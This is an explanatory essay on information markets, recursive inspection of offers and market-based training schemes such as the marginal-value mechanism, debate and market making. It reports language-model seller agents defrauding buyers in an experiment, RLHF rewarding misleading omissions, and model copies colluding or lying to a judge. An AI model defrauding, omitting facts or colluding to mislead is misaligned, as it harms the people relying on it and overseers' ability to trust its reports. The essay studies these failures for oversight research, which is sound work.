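If everyone will eventually know the outcome, the buyer can pay for accuracy directly. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh note that in such cases buyers can use proper scoring rules to price information. A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the probability he stated and what happened. It is proper if he expects to earn the most by stating the probability he believes.

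The logarithmic score in the bankruptcy example is proper. Suppose the buyer pays the seller 100 for each nat by which he improves her score, and the seller pays her if he makes it worse. The seller knows both facts, so he believes the probability of bankruptcy is 0.2.

| Forecast the seller gives her | If the company goes bankrupt | If it survives | His average payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
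| 0.4, based on the missed payment | He receives 139 | He pays 41 | He pays 4.70 |
| 0.2, based on both facts | He receives 69 | He pays 12 | He receives 4.40 |

He now loses money on the omission that would have earned him up to 31 if the buyer had paid on inspection. The buyer only has to record her forecast before she reads the report and wait until the end of the year. She doesn't have to know about the bank or work out what he left out.

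The same payments can also give the seller a reason to do research. Before he does any, the two facts are worth only about 0.024 nats on average, because the company has missed a payment in just one case in 16. At 100 per nat, he expects to earn about 2.40, so he won't do research that costs 4. At 200 per nat he will, and an honest forecast is still his best choice. But if accuracy is worth only 100 per nat to the buyer, she is better off without the research, because it costs more than it is worth to her.

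A seller who is confident and wrong can owe a lot. If he forecasts a 0.99 chance that the company will fail and it survives, he has to pay about 450. He therefore needs to make a deposit, so scoring rules, much like bonds, exclude sellers who can't afford one.

Many reports are never clearly shown to be right or wrong, which is a greater limitation. A business plan or a literature review makes no single prediction to score. The buyer's decision can also hide the outcome. If a report persuades her to cancel a project, nobody will find out whether the project would have succeeded. This is a particular problem for information markets, because the most valuable reports are those that change what the buyer does.

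### How sellers behave in experiments

Dulleck and colleagues tested several of these ideas on 936 students in a laboratory game. Each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be big or small, but only the seller could tell which. An expensive treatment, which cost the seller 6, solved either problem, while a cheap one, which cost 2, solved only the small one. The buyer earned 10 if the treatment worked, minus the seller's price. The game lasted 16 rounds.

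The researchers varied the rules. Under liability, sellers had to provide a treatment that solved the problem. Under verifiability, buyers could see which treatment they got, and sellers had to charge the price they had posted for it. In other versions, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, choose among four sellers, or do both.

| Rules | Buyers who traded | Big problems given the cheap treatment | Share of the possible gain achieved |
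| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Competition and reputation | 85% | 64% | 14% |
| Liability | 82% | Impossible | 84% |

Only liability made a large difference. It was stronger in this game than any refund or bond, because the software prevented sellers from providing an inadequate treatment, so nobody had to detect or prove one. The 84 percent is therefore the result under a perfect guarantee, and a bond that depends on exposing false reports would probably achieve less.

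In Dulleck and colleagues' experiment, reputation brought in more buyers and lowered from 88 to 62 percent the share of sellers who charged for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one. It didn't stop sellers from giving the cheap treatment to buyers who needed the expensive one. The researchers contrast this with experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, where buyers could see exactly what quality they had received and reputation did make trade more efficient. A seller's reputation should therefore be a better guide to the quality of his forecasts, which buyers can compare with events, than to the quality of measurements that nobody repeats.

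The failure of verifiability matters for inspection because in both cases the buyer sees what she gets but not whether the seller acted honestly. In theory, verifiability should have worked, because a seller who prices the cheap treatment at 6 and the expensive one at 10 earns 4 on either and has no reason to cheat. But sellers set equal profit margins only about 4 percent of the time. Most chose prices that made the cheap treatment more profitable, and many buyers accepted them.

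A buyer of information could apply the same principle by paying equally for an investigation whether it finds "A" or "B". The seller would then have no reason to prefer the more exciting result, but could also skip the investigation and still collect the fee.

Even with no rules, 27 percent of sellers provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, ran the same game with GPT-5.1 in every role and found less honesty. The seller agents tried to defraud buyers whenever the rules allowed it, even in repeated play, unless the researchers told them to care about others. Buyer agents mostly looked for low prices and ignored what the profit margins implied about the seller's incentives.

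Reputation had little effect here either. It often slightly reduced inadequate treatment, but it increased unnecessary treatment and had no consistent effect on overall welfare. Buyers in this game knew only how a seller had treated them, so a real market could do better by publishing each seller's record. They also knew when the game would end, which weakens any incentive to protect a reputation. One model's behaviour, especially an older model's, doesn't reliably predict how others will behave.

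The seller agents' instructions mattered far more. When Erlei and Meub told the agents to dislike unequal outcomes or to maximise everyone's total benefit, fraud almost disappeared. It is unclear whether a seller would choose such instructions for his own agent.

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, tested this with human sellers, who could let a language model set their prices and choose treatments. Most did. When sellers could choose the model's objective, the two most popular choices were their own profit and the total benefit to both sides. When buyers could see the objective, they favoured sellers whose models aimed at the total benefit, and the market became very efficient even without liability. These gains disappeared when the objectives were hidden.

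None of these experiments let buyers inspect what they were buying, and the sellers offered treatments rather than information. Still, the result on disclosed objectives suggests a use for the hardware that makes erasure verifiable. If a seller's agent wrote the report inside a trusted execution environment, an attestation could show the buyer which instructions the agent had followed, but not whether the seller had given it all the facts he knew.

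## Letting the buyer agent buy information about an offer

In the bankruptcy example, the seller misled the buyer by leaving out the bank's agreement to wait. Someone else may know about the agreement and be willing to sell that fact. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore propose recursive inspection, in which the buyer agent can buy further information to help judge an offer.

Choosing whether to buy an offer is a decision with an uncertain payoff, so information that improves this choice has value, just as information about the principal's original question does. Sellers can therefore offer to sell information about an existing offer, then information about that new offer, and so on.

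### A claim, a check and a reply

The agent first posts the principal's question and collects offers. Before it decides which to buy, it posts that decision as a new question and collects offers that might help. It repeats this down to a depth fixed in advance. (The pseudocode in the paper has no depth limit and would call itself forever, but the formal definition has one.) The agent then makes the decisions, starting with the deepest. It forgets each offer it declines, but keeps everything it buys until the principal makes her choice.

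Suppose a principal is thinking of buying a heater. She would gain 60 if it is reliable and lose 40 if it isn't. She thinks the chance that it is reliable is 0.3, so buying it would lose her 10 on average, and she plans not to. Three sellers have something to offer.

| Offer | Content | Price | Chance of reliability after reading this and the rows above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test | Five of 1,000 of these heaters failed within a year. | 5 | 0.7 |
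| Check | On average, one heater in 1,000 fails. | 3 | 0.2 |
| Reply | The average of one in 1,000 covers only the first month. | 2 | 0.6 |

The agent starts with the reply. It can see all three texts, so it puts the chance at 0.6, which makes the heater worth 20 to the principal. If it declines the reply, it will forget it and make the next decision with only the test and the check. It will then put the chance at 0.2 and buy the check, because otherwise it would buy the test and the principal would buy what looks like a bad heater. Declining the reply would therefore leave the principal with no heater and a bill for 3.

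If the agent buys the reply, it doesn't need the check, so it declines the check and buys the test. The principal then buys the heater. She can expect to gain 20, minus 7 for the two reports. The agent therefore buys the reply.

| Depth | What the agent buys | Does she buy the heater? | Her expected gain, judged by all three texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The test | Yes | 15 |
| 2 | The check | No | −3 |
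| 3 | The test and the reply | Yes | 13 |

A depth of 2 gives the worst result here because it stops at a misleading check that a third seller could have answered. If the check had been sound, a depth of 1 would have led her to buy a bad heater. She can't know in advance whether the check is sound.

### Why the agent must keep what it buys

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh compare this procedure with a simpler one, the successive inspection protocol, which applies the Information Bazaar's method recursively. Under this protocol, each purchase helps only with the decision one level up, so information the agent bought to judge an offer is no longer available when the principal makes her final choice.

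Their example of what can go wrong is a choice between raw legumes, rice and boiled legumes. Boiled legumes are the best meal, rice is somewhat unhealthy, and raw legumes are toxic. Two first-level offers state that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy, and a second-level offer states that boiling removes the toxins. All three offers could be free.

Under the successive protocol, the agent knows about boiling when it chooses between the first two offers, so it knows that boiled legumes are the best meal. But the principal won't know about boiling when she chooses. If the agent passes on only the warning about rice, she may eat raw legumes. The best it can do is tell her that legumes are toxic, so she eats rice.

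Under the recursive protocol, she learns all three facts and eats boiled legumes. The agent also considers her original question at every level, so it can buy the fact about boiling both to help her cook and to judge the other offers.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh consider the successive protocol suitable if every seller has the same information, presumably because a seller who knew about the toxins would then also know about boiling and could put both facts in one offer.

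### The optimality theorem

The recursive protocol doesn't always produce the best set of purchases. In the heater example, the principal would have gained 15 instead of 13 if the agent had bought only the test. The reply was useful only because it stopped the agent from acting on the check. In general, it would be cheapest to buy only what leads to the right choice and skip everything that helped the agent find it, but the agent can't find it without that help.

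The theorem instead compares protocols by their average result, before anyone knows what the sellers will offer. It covers what Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call admissible purchase protocols. In these, each decision can depend on the offers the agent is choosing between, the offers at earlier levels, and anything it has bought at deeper levels. It can't depend on deeper offers that the agent declined. Let U be the payoff from the principal's final choice minus the price of every purchase at every level. If *x*\* is the recursive protocol, ξ is any other admissible protocol, and I stands for all the offers, the theorem states:

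E[U(ξ(I))] ≤ E[U(*x*\*(I))]

The proof turns the other protocol into the recursive one, one level at a time. It first replaces the rule for the principal's final choice with the best choice given what the agent has bought. It then replaces the rule for buying first-level offers with the best rule given the new final choice, and continues in this way to the deepest level. If no replacement lowers the average result, the recursive protocol must be at least as good as the original.

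If reading is free, extra depth can't hurt on average, because an agent can always ignore the deepest level. The poor result at a depth of 2 in the heater example is bad luck, since extra depth can still hurt in individual cases.

However, the proof has a gap. It assumes that the principal learns only from the contents of what the agent bought, but she might also learn from which items it chose to buy. In the earlier example, A pays 100 with probability 0.6, otherwise B does, and a message naming the right option costs 30. The recursive protocol buys the message only when it is "B", for an average result of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 70 = 88.

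Now suppose a useless item is also on offer for free. Under another protocol, the agent reads the message but never buys it. It takes the free item if the message is "B" and takes nothing if the message is "A". A principal who knows this code always picks the right option and gets 100. Her choice depends only on what the agent acquired, so the protocol is admissible, and it beats the recursive one.

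The first replacement in the proof breaks the code. The free item contains nothing about A or B, so a principal who relies on its contents picks A every time and averages 60. The argument works if the rival protocol's choice of purchases reveals nothing beyond the contents of the items. A market designer would want to ban such codes anyway, since they are a way to expropriate the seller. But honest purchases and refusals also reveal something, so banning these codes would not be enough to meet the condition.

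### Agents that update badly

The theorem also assumes that all the agents are Bayesian, meaning that they revise probabilities correctly when they learn something, and that they start with the same probabilities, called a common prior. Language models don't reliably revise probabilities correctly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models on games of 20 Questions and on a fictional science of proteins, and compared their stated probabilities with the correct ones. The models generally violated Bayes' rule, but did much better when they could reason at length and run code.

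This is encouraging for a market that uses strong models, but the protein task was easier in one respect, because the researchers' program had a precise rule for how likely each observation was. An agent that reads about five failed heaters has to estimate how often a manufacturer would publish such a test if the heater were bad, and code can't calculate that without an assumption about manufacturers.

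Filbry and colleagues also asked for related probabilities in separate chats, to see whether the answers were consistent with each other. Recursive inspection depends on this consistency. If a different instance handles each level, the instance that buys the reply must correctly predict how the next one will use it.

Other errors could get worse with depth. A Bayesian can't expect new evidence to move her belief in a particular direction, because she should already have moved it that way. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used this principle to test models on forecasts, contested opinions and decisions about academic papers, measuring whether a model's starting belief predicted how that belief would change. In a wide range of models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4, beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned.

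An agent with this habit might initially favor an offer, buy information that supports it, and dismiss the corrections. It would then pay for several levels of inspection and become more confident in its first impression. He and colleagues tested models that are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed, but the theorem does not rule it out.

### Will anyone sell the corrections?

The theorem compares protocols under the same distribution of offers. In a real market, sellers would respond to what agents buy, and a protocol that rewards corrections should attract more of them. The theorem can't show how many more, or whether there would be any.

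There is some reason to expect them, because the more harm an offer would do, the more a correction is worth to the buyer. If a seller asks 30 for the report that omits the bank's agreement to wait, a buyer who accepts pays 30 and loses about 4.70 more because the report makes her forecast worse. A correction that prevents the purchase is therefore worth at least 34.70 to her. Without recursive inspection, nobody could sell her that correction in time to save her the money.

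But the agent won't buy a check that only confirms a claim it was going to accept, just as it won't buy other research that finds nothing new. If each check costs the checker 2 and sells for 3, he has to find fault with at least two thirds of the claims he examines to break even. This gives him a reason to exaggerate faults, and the agent has to rely on the next level to catch him.

The heater example also shows how a checker can lose a sale he deserved. The reply repeats his figure of one in 1,000, so the agent buys the reply for 2 and gets the figure without paying him 3.

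Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh intend the protocol for information that sellers already have and can retrieve cheaply, such as the bank's agreement. They consider it unsuitable if sellers would have to produce information at high cost to answer a question, for example by running a new laboratory test.

### Who pays, and when to stop

The principal pays for purchases at every level, including those that only persuade the agent to decline something. The model leaves out the cost of reading offers. Suppose every question attracts ten offers and the depth is 3. If the agent opens one further market for each set of offers, as in the published algorithm, it receives 30 offers. If it opened a separate market for each offer, it would receive 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110. At a cent per offer, reading each one just once would cost $11.10 instead of $0.30.

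The amount at stake should therefore limit how far the agent investigates an offer. Ventirozos and Shardlow give two examples in *Paying to Know*, with invented prices. An agent looking for a used car under £9,000 buys a summary of the service history for £0.25 and a fuller set of records for £1.50. It pays £20 towards an independent inspection only if the car still looks good. For a replacement belt costing £15 to £35, the agent spends a few pence at most, mainly to confirm that the part fits. Buying the cheap evidence first saves money because the agent can stop after a bad result, before it pays for the more expensive evidence.

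They suggest that the agent stop when further information is worth less than its price, or less than the trouble of asking its principal. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) proposes a similar test, in which the agent acquires more information only if the expected gain divided by the cost is above a threshold. A relevance score isn't enough to make this decision when prices differ. For example, the agent should skip a highly relevant report worth 8 if its price is 10, but buy a less relevant one worth 5 if its price is 1.

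This test compares stopping now with making one more purchase and then stopping, so it can end a search too early if two items are valuable only together. For example, someone who doesn't know that legumes are toxic or that boiling helps may gain little from learning just one of these facts.

Models may also keep paying for inspections when they should stop. In one example from *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), two models could each pay to inspect up to 14 candidates before choosing one. Both found the same leading candidate early, worth 93.29. The model not trained on such tasks inspected all 14, paid 134, and lost 40.71. The trained model stopped after eight inspections, paid 27, and kept 66.29.

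Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, looked for the cause. They gave agents questions to answer with a search tool and sometimes replaced the results with unrelated text. The agents recognised results from a failed source as useless 97 to 100 percent of the time, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped searching and answered on only one of 284 questions. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

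Stating a price for each search in the prompt didn't solve the problem. The smaller models kept searching until their last permitted action, and Haiku answered almost every question regardless of the evidence. The reliable solution was to have the surrounding software force an answer after the agent judged five results in a row useless. This raised every model's success rate when the source failed throughout.

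Zhang and colleagues tested mostly small models, and Claude Sonnet 5 partly responded to the evidence without help. The searches also had no real cost to the agents. Still, it would be prudent to have ordinary software enforce the depth and budget limits in a recursive market and close a level after several useless offers in a row. Otherwise, an agent that buys too much at each level will multiply the mistake.

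### Charging sellers for the agent's attention

In September 2024, before the paper with Tran-Thanh, Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir proposed a way to make sellers pay for inspection. Each seller bids for the agent's attention. If the highest bid is more than it costs the agent to consider an offer, the highest bidder pays the bid and the agent inspects that seller's offer. A sub-agent decides whether to buy the offer, and other sellers can bid for the sub-agent's attention in the same way. He imagined this on a shopping site, where an "information ad" would appear with its contents hidden until the shopper's agent bought it.

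A seller who charges 7 can afford to bid up to 3.50 if he expects the agent to accept half the time, but only 0.14 if he expects it to accept 2 percent of the time. If considering an offer costs the agent 0.20, the bids pay for its time and keep out sellers who send the same worthless text to everyone.

But sellers bid according to what a sale is worth to them. The heater's manufacturer earns money from the heater as well as from the report, so he can give the favourable test away and still outbid an independent laboratory. A rival manufacturer has a similar reason to pay to draw attention to the check. There might therefore be many corrections for products with strong competitors, but few where nobody profits from making them.

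An agent with only one slot for each decision would hear from whichever side had more money. It could reserve a second slot for offers that contradict the leading one, but it would first have to read enough offers to identify those that do.

### The infonomy-server software

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have built infonomy-server, a working version of the recursive protocol. According to a copy of its project page, Ecosyste.ms' *infonomy-server*, a buyer posts a question and the server sends it to sellers whose filters match it. Human sellers can answer in their own time, while bots run on the server and return either fixed text or a language model's output. Each answer has public details and a private part. When the buyer asks for an inspection, a language model reads the private part, posts further questions if it needs help, and decides what to buy.

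Recursive inspection creates a problem that ordinary inspection doesn't, because a fact-checker has to see a claim to check it. If the agent showed an unsold report to every potential fact-checker, they would all get it for free. The server therefore shows questions about an offer only to bots, the seller who made the offer, and buyers who have already paid for it. This protects the seller but excludes most of the people who might know that he is wrong. A bot could supply a fact it already has, such as the average failure rate of heaters, but it couldn't telephone the bank.

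Corrections can also reveal the information they correct. If the agent buys a check that quotes the test and then declines the test, the principal can read the test's main result in the check. The project's to-do list includes hiding answers about any offer the agent didn't buy, even if it bought the answers. That would prevent the leak, but the principal would pay for some information she never gets to use, and the protocol would differ from the one in the theorem, which keeps every purchase until the final choice.

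The copy predates the paper, so the software may have improved since. The server then tracked balances and enforced budgets, but payments, software tests and an initial supply of buyers and sellers were still on the to-do list. The server inspected every offer it received. Choosing among offers with something like Google's advertising system was also on the list, so bids for attention were still only an idea.

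The paper contains no experiment or user data. Pallavi Sudhir's university page lists recursive information markets among his current work, in connection with training models, but mentions no trial. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published results from real users.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest four uses for the server. It could run a question-and-answer site that pays for good answers, or let shoppers buy product inspections from private laboratories. It could also attach fact-checks to web pages and social media posts, as X's Community Notes does, to help readers decide whether to believe a post. Forecasters on prediction markets could use it to buy information relevant to their bets.

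Product inspections and fact-checks would benefit most from a second level, because the seller of a claim often has something to gain from it. But forecasting would be a better first test because the outcome eventually becomes public, whereas a shopper may never learn whether the heater she rejected was reliable, and readers may never agree on whether a post was true. Researchers could give two groups of forecasters the same budget, allow one group recursive inspection and the other only one level, and compare the accuracy of their forecasts after paying for the information.

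## Using market rewards to train a model to inform truthfully

The seller in an information market can also be a language model that is still in training. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a numerical reward for each output, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. In 2024 Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir proposed a method called reinforcement learning from market feedback, in which the model receives a buyer's problem, offers an answer at a price, and gets its profit as the reward.

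The buyers are the people who would otherwise rate the model's answers, with buyer agents to help them. Each buyer has a problem to solve and has to pay for the information, so they lose something if they judge it carelessly. Someone who just clicks on the better of two answers doesn't have that incentive to be careful.

In ordinary training, the developer owns the model and a rater can read every answer before scoring it, so Arrow's paradox isn't an obstacle. It becomes one if models trade with each other during training. In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) imagine a group of models that solve a problem together. Each model adds a step to the reasoning, human feedback sets the final reward, and bids set the intermediate rewards. A model might bid to read only part of the reasoning, but it would have to see that part to know what to bid.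 They suggest having another language model inspect the text, place the bid and then lose its context, as in the Information Bazaar.

### Why human feedback rewards omissions

The usual way to train a model on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their scores, and the predictions serve as rewards.

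Like a buyer agent that has read only one offer, a rater may not know what an answer leaves out. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore treat her score as the answer's ex-post value. In the earlier bankruptcy example, that value was 0.311 for the report that left out the bank's agreement to wait and 0.044 for the full report. If raters score answers this way, RLHF gives the misleading answer about seven times the reward of the complete one.

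This problem should get worse as models come to know more than the people who rate them. Scalable oversight is the search for feedback that still works in that situation.

One remedy is to delay the rating. *RLHS* (2025) argues that ratings based on immediate satisfaction can reward a chatbot for manipulating its users' expectations. In its method, a user acts on the chatbot's advice, for instance by buying a product, and a model then simulates what happens next. The evaluator gives feedback after seeing the simulated outcome. This helps only if the simulation includes whatever the chatbot left out. A simulation that also left out the bank would produce too many bankruptcies and make the partial report look accurate.

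### Paying each speaker for what it added

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose asking the model itself what is missing. In a market, the only person who knows about the bank may not be selling anything. But in training, a developer can run many copies of a model that all have the same information, so if the first copy knows about the bank, the second does too.

They call their scheme the marginal-value mechanism:

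1. The judge, who has a decision to make, notes what she would choose with no help.
2. The first copy makes a statement, and the judge notes what she would choose now.
3. Further copies speak in turn, and the judge notes her choice after each statement. The process ends when the next copy expects to earn less by speaking than by staying silent.
4. The judge uses everything she has heard to estimate how good each of those choices was. Each copy's reward is the value of the choice after its statement, minus the value of the choice before it, minus the cost of the statement.

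Let *x*ₙ be the judge's choice after statement *n*, U(*x*ₙ) its payoff and *p*ₙ the cost of the statement. The reward for speaker *n* is:

Rₙ = E[U(*x*ₙ) − U(*x*ₙ₋₁) − *p*ₙ | all statements]

In the bankruptcy example, the judge's choice is her forecast, which goes from 0.1 to 0.4 when she hears of the missed payment and then to 0.2 when she hears of the bank's agreement. Once she knows both facts, she uses 0.2 to calculate everyone's reward. If the second speaker supplies the fact about the bank, it earns:

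0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) ≈ 0.092

The table gives the rewards if statements cost nothing.

| First speaker | Second speaker | First speaker's reward | Second speaker's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mentions only the missed payment | Stays silent | 0.311 | 0 |
| Mentions only the missed payment | Adds the bank's agreement | −0.047 | 0.092 |
| Gives both facts | Stays silent | 0.044 | 0 |

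A second speaker that tries to maximise its own reward will always mention the bank if the first hasn't. The first speaker therefore gets −0.047 for the partial claim and 0.044 for full disclosure, so full disclosure is its better choice.

Splitting a statement into parts doesn't change the total reward, which always equals the improvement from the judge's original choice to her last one, minus the cost of the statements. A model therefore can't earn more by releasing its information gradually. In the second row, for example, −0.047 and 0.092 add up to the 0.044 that one speaker earns for giving both facts (allowing for rounding).

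Vincent Conitzer's *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (2012) describes an earlier scheme that also pays agents for the marginal information they report. It scores them against the event itself, so it works only when everyone eventually learns the outcome. The newer mechanism scores them against the judge's final opinion instead, so it also works for questions that nobody will ever settle. The average reward is the same under both if the judge's opinion is correct given everything the speakers know, but the rewards are only as reliable as that opinion.

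### What the theorem predicts

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also work out what the speakers would do if each chose the best statement for itself and correctly expected the later ones to do the same. According to their theorem, the first speaker chooses from the statements that no later speaker can profitably extend. It makes the one with the highest ex-post value, as judged from that statement alone, and all the other speakers stay silent.

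A statement can pass this test even if someone has a reply to it, as long as that reply would not survive the replies to it. If a second speaker could cast doubt on the first statement but a third could profitably refute that reply, the second speaker would expect to lose and would say nothing.

According to the printed proof, a profitable reply by the second speaker would contradict the assumption that everyone chooses the best statement. That isn't quite enough, because the second speaker could make the reply. The missing step is that the first speaker could have included it. All the copies know the same things, and the cost of a combined statement is the sum of the costs of its parts, so the first speaker can say everything the later ones would have said and collect their rewards as well as its own. None of those rewards is negative, since any speaker can earn zero by staying silent, so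 the first speaker does at least as well by including everything.

If training reached this equilibrium, the critics would never speak. The developer could then use the first speaker's answer by itself once training is over. During training, however, a critic that never has anything to criticise may get worse at it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposes training models through debate, gives a similar warning that agents might learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to the next dishonest agent. A developer could reduce this risk by sometimes replacing the first speaker with an older or deliberately misleading one.

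### When the truth costs too much to defend

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use a counterexample to show that their mechanism doesn't always produce the best statement. In it, a judge must choose between an old plan and a new one. The better plan has a payoff of 1 and the other has a payoff of 0. The new plan is better, but the judge initially favours the old one.

A cheap claim would persuade her to switch to the new plan, and a cheap refutation would persuade her to switch back. A defence of the claim would cost 100 and settle the matter in favour of the new plan. The table omits the small costs of the claim and the refutation.

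| Statements made | Her final choice | Reward for the claim | Reward for the refutation | Reward for the defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | New plan | 1 | – | – |
| Claim and refutation | Old plan | −1 | 1 | – |
| Claim, refutation and defence | New plan | 1 | −1 | −99 |

No speaker will pay 100 to gain 1, so nobody would answer the refutation. The first speaker expects this and so doesn't make the claim. The judge keeps the old plan, although one cheap sentence would have led her to the better one.

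The defence might be a long proof that takes an expert days to check. The refutation only has to be incomplete, not false. A true but surprising medical result can be in this position if answering an obvious objection to it requires a new trial.

The outcome changes if more is at stake, for example if the better plan pays 150. A speaker who defends the claim would then earn 50, and the one who refuted it would lose 150. So nobody refutes the claim, the defence isn't needed, and the first speaker earns 150 for one cheap sentence. In this example the judge can therefore never lose more than 100, the cost of the defence.

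Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove a general limit of this kind but haven't done so. They want a mechanism that makes the model always give the statement that is best given everything it knows. The judge would then act on what she would want if she were as well informed as the model, which they call extrapolating her volition. The model can't just tell her everything it knows, because nobody could read it all.

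### Collusion and the last word

The total reward in the marginal-value mechanism isn't fixed, so the speakers can sometimes earn more as a group by misleading the judge. In the bankruptcy example, two copies together earn 0.311 if neither mentions the bank and 0.044 if one does. The second copy gives up 0.092 by staying silent, but the first gains 0.358.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh argue that the number of speakers should be open-ended for this reason. If two copies don't mention the bank, a third can earn 0.092 by mentioning it, and if the third doesn't, a fourth can. With any fixed number, the speakers could agree on the statements that earned the most in total, and no new speaker could enter and undermine the agreement.

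This argument is weaker for copies of one model than for competing sellers. If one copy tends to stay silent, the others will too, and adding more may not help. The result also depends heavily on how the developer applies the rewards. Reinforcing each statement according to its speaker's own reward will encourage the second copy to mention the bank, while adding the rewards together and reinforcing the whole conversation will encourage silence. Adding critics from a different model family would also help, though they might not know everything the first speaker knew.

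A fixed limit also lets the last speaker say anything without being corrected. Suppose the bank has refused to wait, so the right forecast is 0.5. The first speaker honestly reports the missed payment and the refusal. The second speaker then falsely claims that the bank has changed its mind, and the judge lowers her forecast to 0.2.

| Speaker | Reward if nobody answers the lie | Reward if a third speaker exposes it |
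| --- | --- | --- |
| First, honest | −0.148 | 0.511 |
| Second, dishonest | 0.193 | −0.223 |
| Third | – | 0.223 |

If the process always ended after two speakers, lying would be profitable and honesty would not. With a third speaker, a liar loses money as long as the third speaker can convince the judge of the lie.

In practice, the judge has to stop accepting statements at some point. A developer could decide at random after each statement whether to allow another, so that no speaker could be sure of having the last word. Speakers would still have an incentive to lie if the chance of a reply was low. In this example, a lie raises the speaker's reward on average unless the chance of someone exposing it is at least about 46 percent.

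### The judge's final opinion

The training method relies on the judge reaching the right conclusion after she has heard all the statements. Her final opinion sets the reward for every speaker, including the earliest, so if she is wrong at the end, speakers can lose reward for all the honest statements they made before then.

Like the theorem about recursive inspection, this theorem avoids the difficulty by assuming a Bayesian judge and a common prior. The model also can't state a falsehood in the usual sense. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh explain that a claim should be read as evidence of what the model chose to say. The judge must then know how likely the model is to claim that the bank has agreed to wait when the bank hasn't. Anyone who knew this would already have solved much of the problem of trusting the model.

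If the second and third speakers contradict each other about the bank and neither can produce a document, more statements won't settle the matter. All the copies have the correct information, but the judge can't tell which one is reporting it. The mechanism is therefore better at correcting omissions, where one further fact is usually enough, than at detecting made-up claims that the judge can't check.

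She also has to work out how much her earlier choices were worth, which is harder than picking the better option. For a forecast this takes simple arithmetic, but for a choice between two business plans she would have to say numerically how much better one was than the other. People may find it hard to give such numbers consistently, and any errors in them become errors in the rewards.

### Debate and market making

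In debate, as Irving and colleagues describe it, two agents state their answers to a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and each agent tries to win. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In their example, the agents are asked where to go on holiday, and one suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

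An agent loses if it abandons Alaska halfway through and suggests Hawaii, even if Hawaii is the best choice, because it has admitted that its first answer was wrong. This gives agents a strong reason to open with their best answer. The marginal-value mechanism would instead reward a later copy for suggesting Hawaii, and the first copy would miss that reward.

Debate is a zero-sum game, so two debaters can't both gain from misleading the judge. However, the reward doesn't depend on how much is at stake. An agent that wins by correcting a trivial error earns as much as one that wins by preventing a disaster.

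Debate may also require less of the judge. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting all the prime numbers up to a very large limit. One agent states the total and how many primes are in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the other agent points to that half. They repeat this until they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check without understanding the whole calculation. The marginal-value mechanism, by contrast, requires her to estimate the value of each choice from the statements alone. However, if she knew that a false total would attract a correction, she could treat silence as evidence that the total was right.

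Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal, *AI safety via market making*, uses two models, a predictor and a trader. The predictor estimates what a person will think about a question by the end of the process. The trader earns reward for showing the person information that moves her opinion as far as possible from the prediction. They continue until the predictions stop changing. The developer then keeps the predictor and discards the trader.

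Hubinger compares this to a prediction market. Someone who can change the probability of an event makes the most money by moving it far from the current price. If the price stays the same even though people could profit by moving it, presumably no remaining argument would move it.

Suppose the trader's reward is the size of the movement, and the predictor starts by repeating the person's current forecast. In the bankruptcy example, mentioning only the missed payment moves the forecast from 0.1 to 0.4 and earns 0.3. Mentioning the bank afterwards lowers the forecast to 0.2 and earns another 0.2. Giving both facts at once earns only 0.1. A trader that plans ahead will therefore release its information in the order that produces the largest total movement.

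Hubinger proposes making the trader myopic, so that it optimises only for the reward from its current statement. A myopic trader would still open with the missed payment. But a well-trained predictor would already account for the coming fact about the bank and forecast 0.2 from the start, so the partial claim would no longer change its forecast.

| Scheme | What a speaker is paid for | Total paid to the speakers |
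| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Winning the judge's verdict | Fixed, since one wins and the other loses |
| Market making | Moving the prediction of what the judge will think | Larger if her opinion swings back and forth |
| Marginal-value mechanism | Improving the judge's choice, according to her final opinion | Equal to the overall improvement, minus costs |

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh present their mechanism as an extension of market making beyond yes-or-no forecasts. Hubinger had already sketched a version in which the predictor can write any answer. Their mechanism adds a reward based on the quality of the judge's decision. In market making, a speaker who changes the judge's mind for the worse is rewarded, at least until the predictor learns to predict a correction. The marginal-value mechanism penalises that speaker as soon as the correction arrives.

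All three schemes can fail if false arguments persuade the judge better than true ones. When she stops changing her mind, she may have found the truth, or the speakers may have run out of arguments that persuade her.

### Experiments on debate and market making

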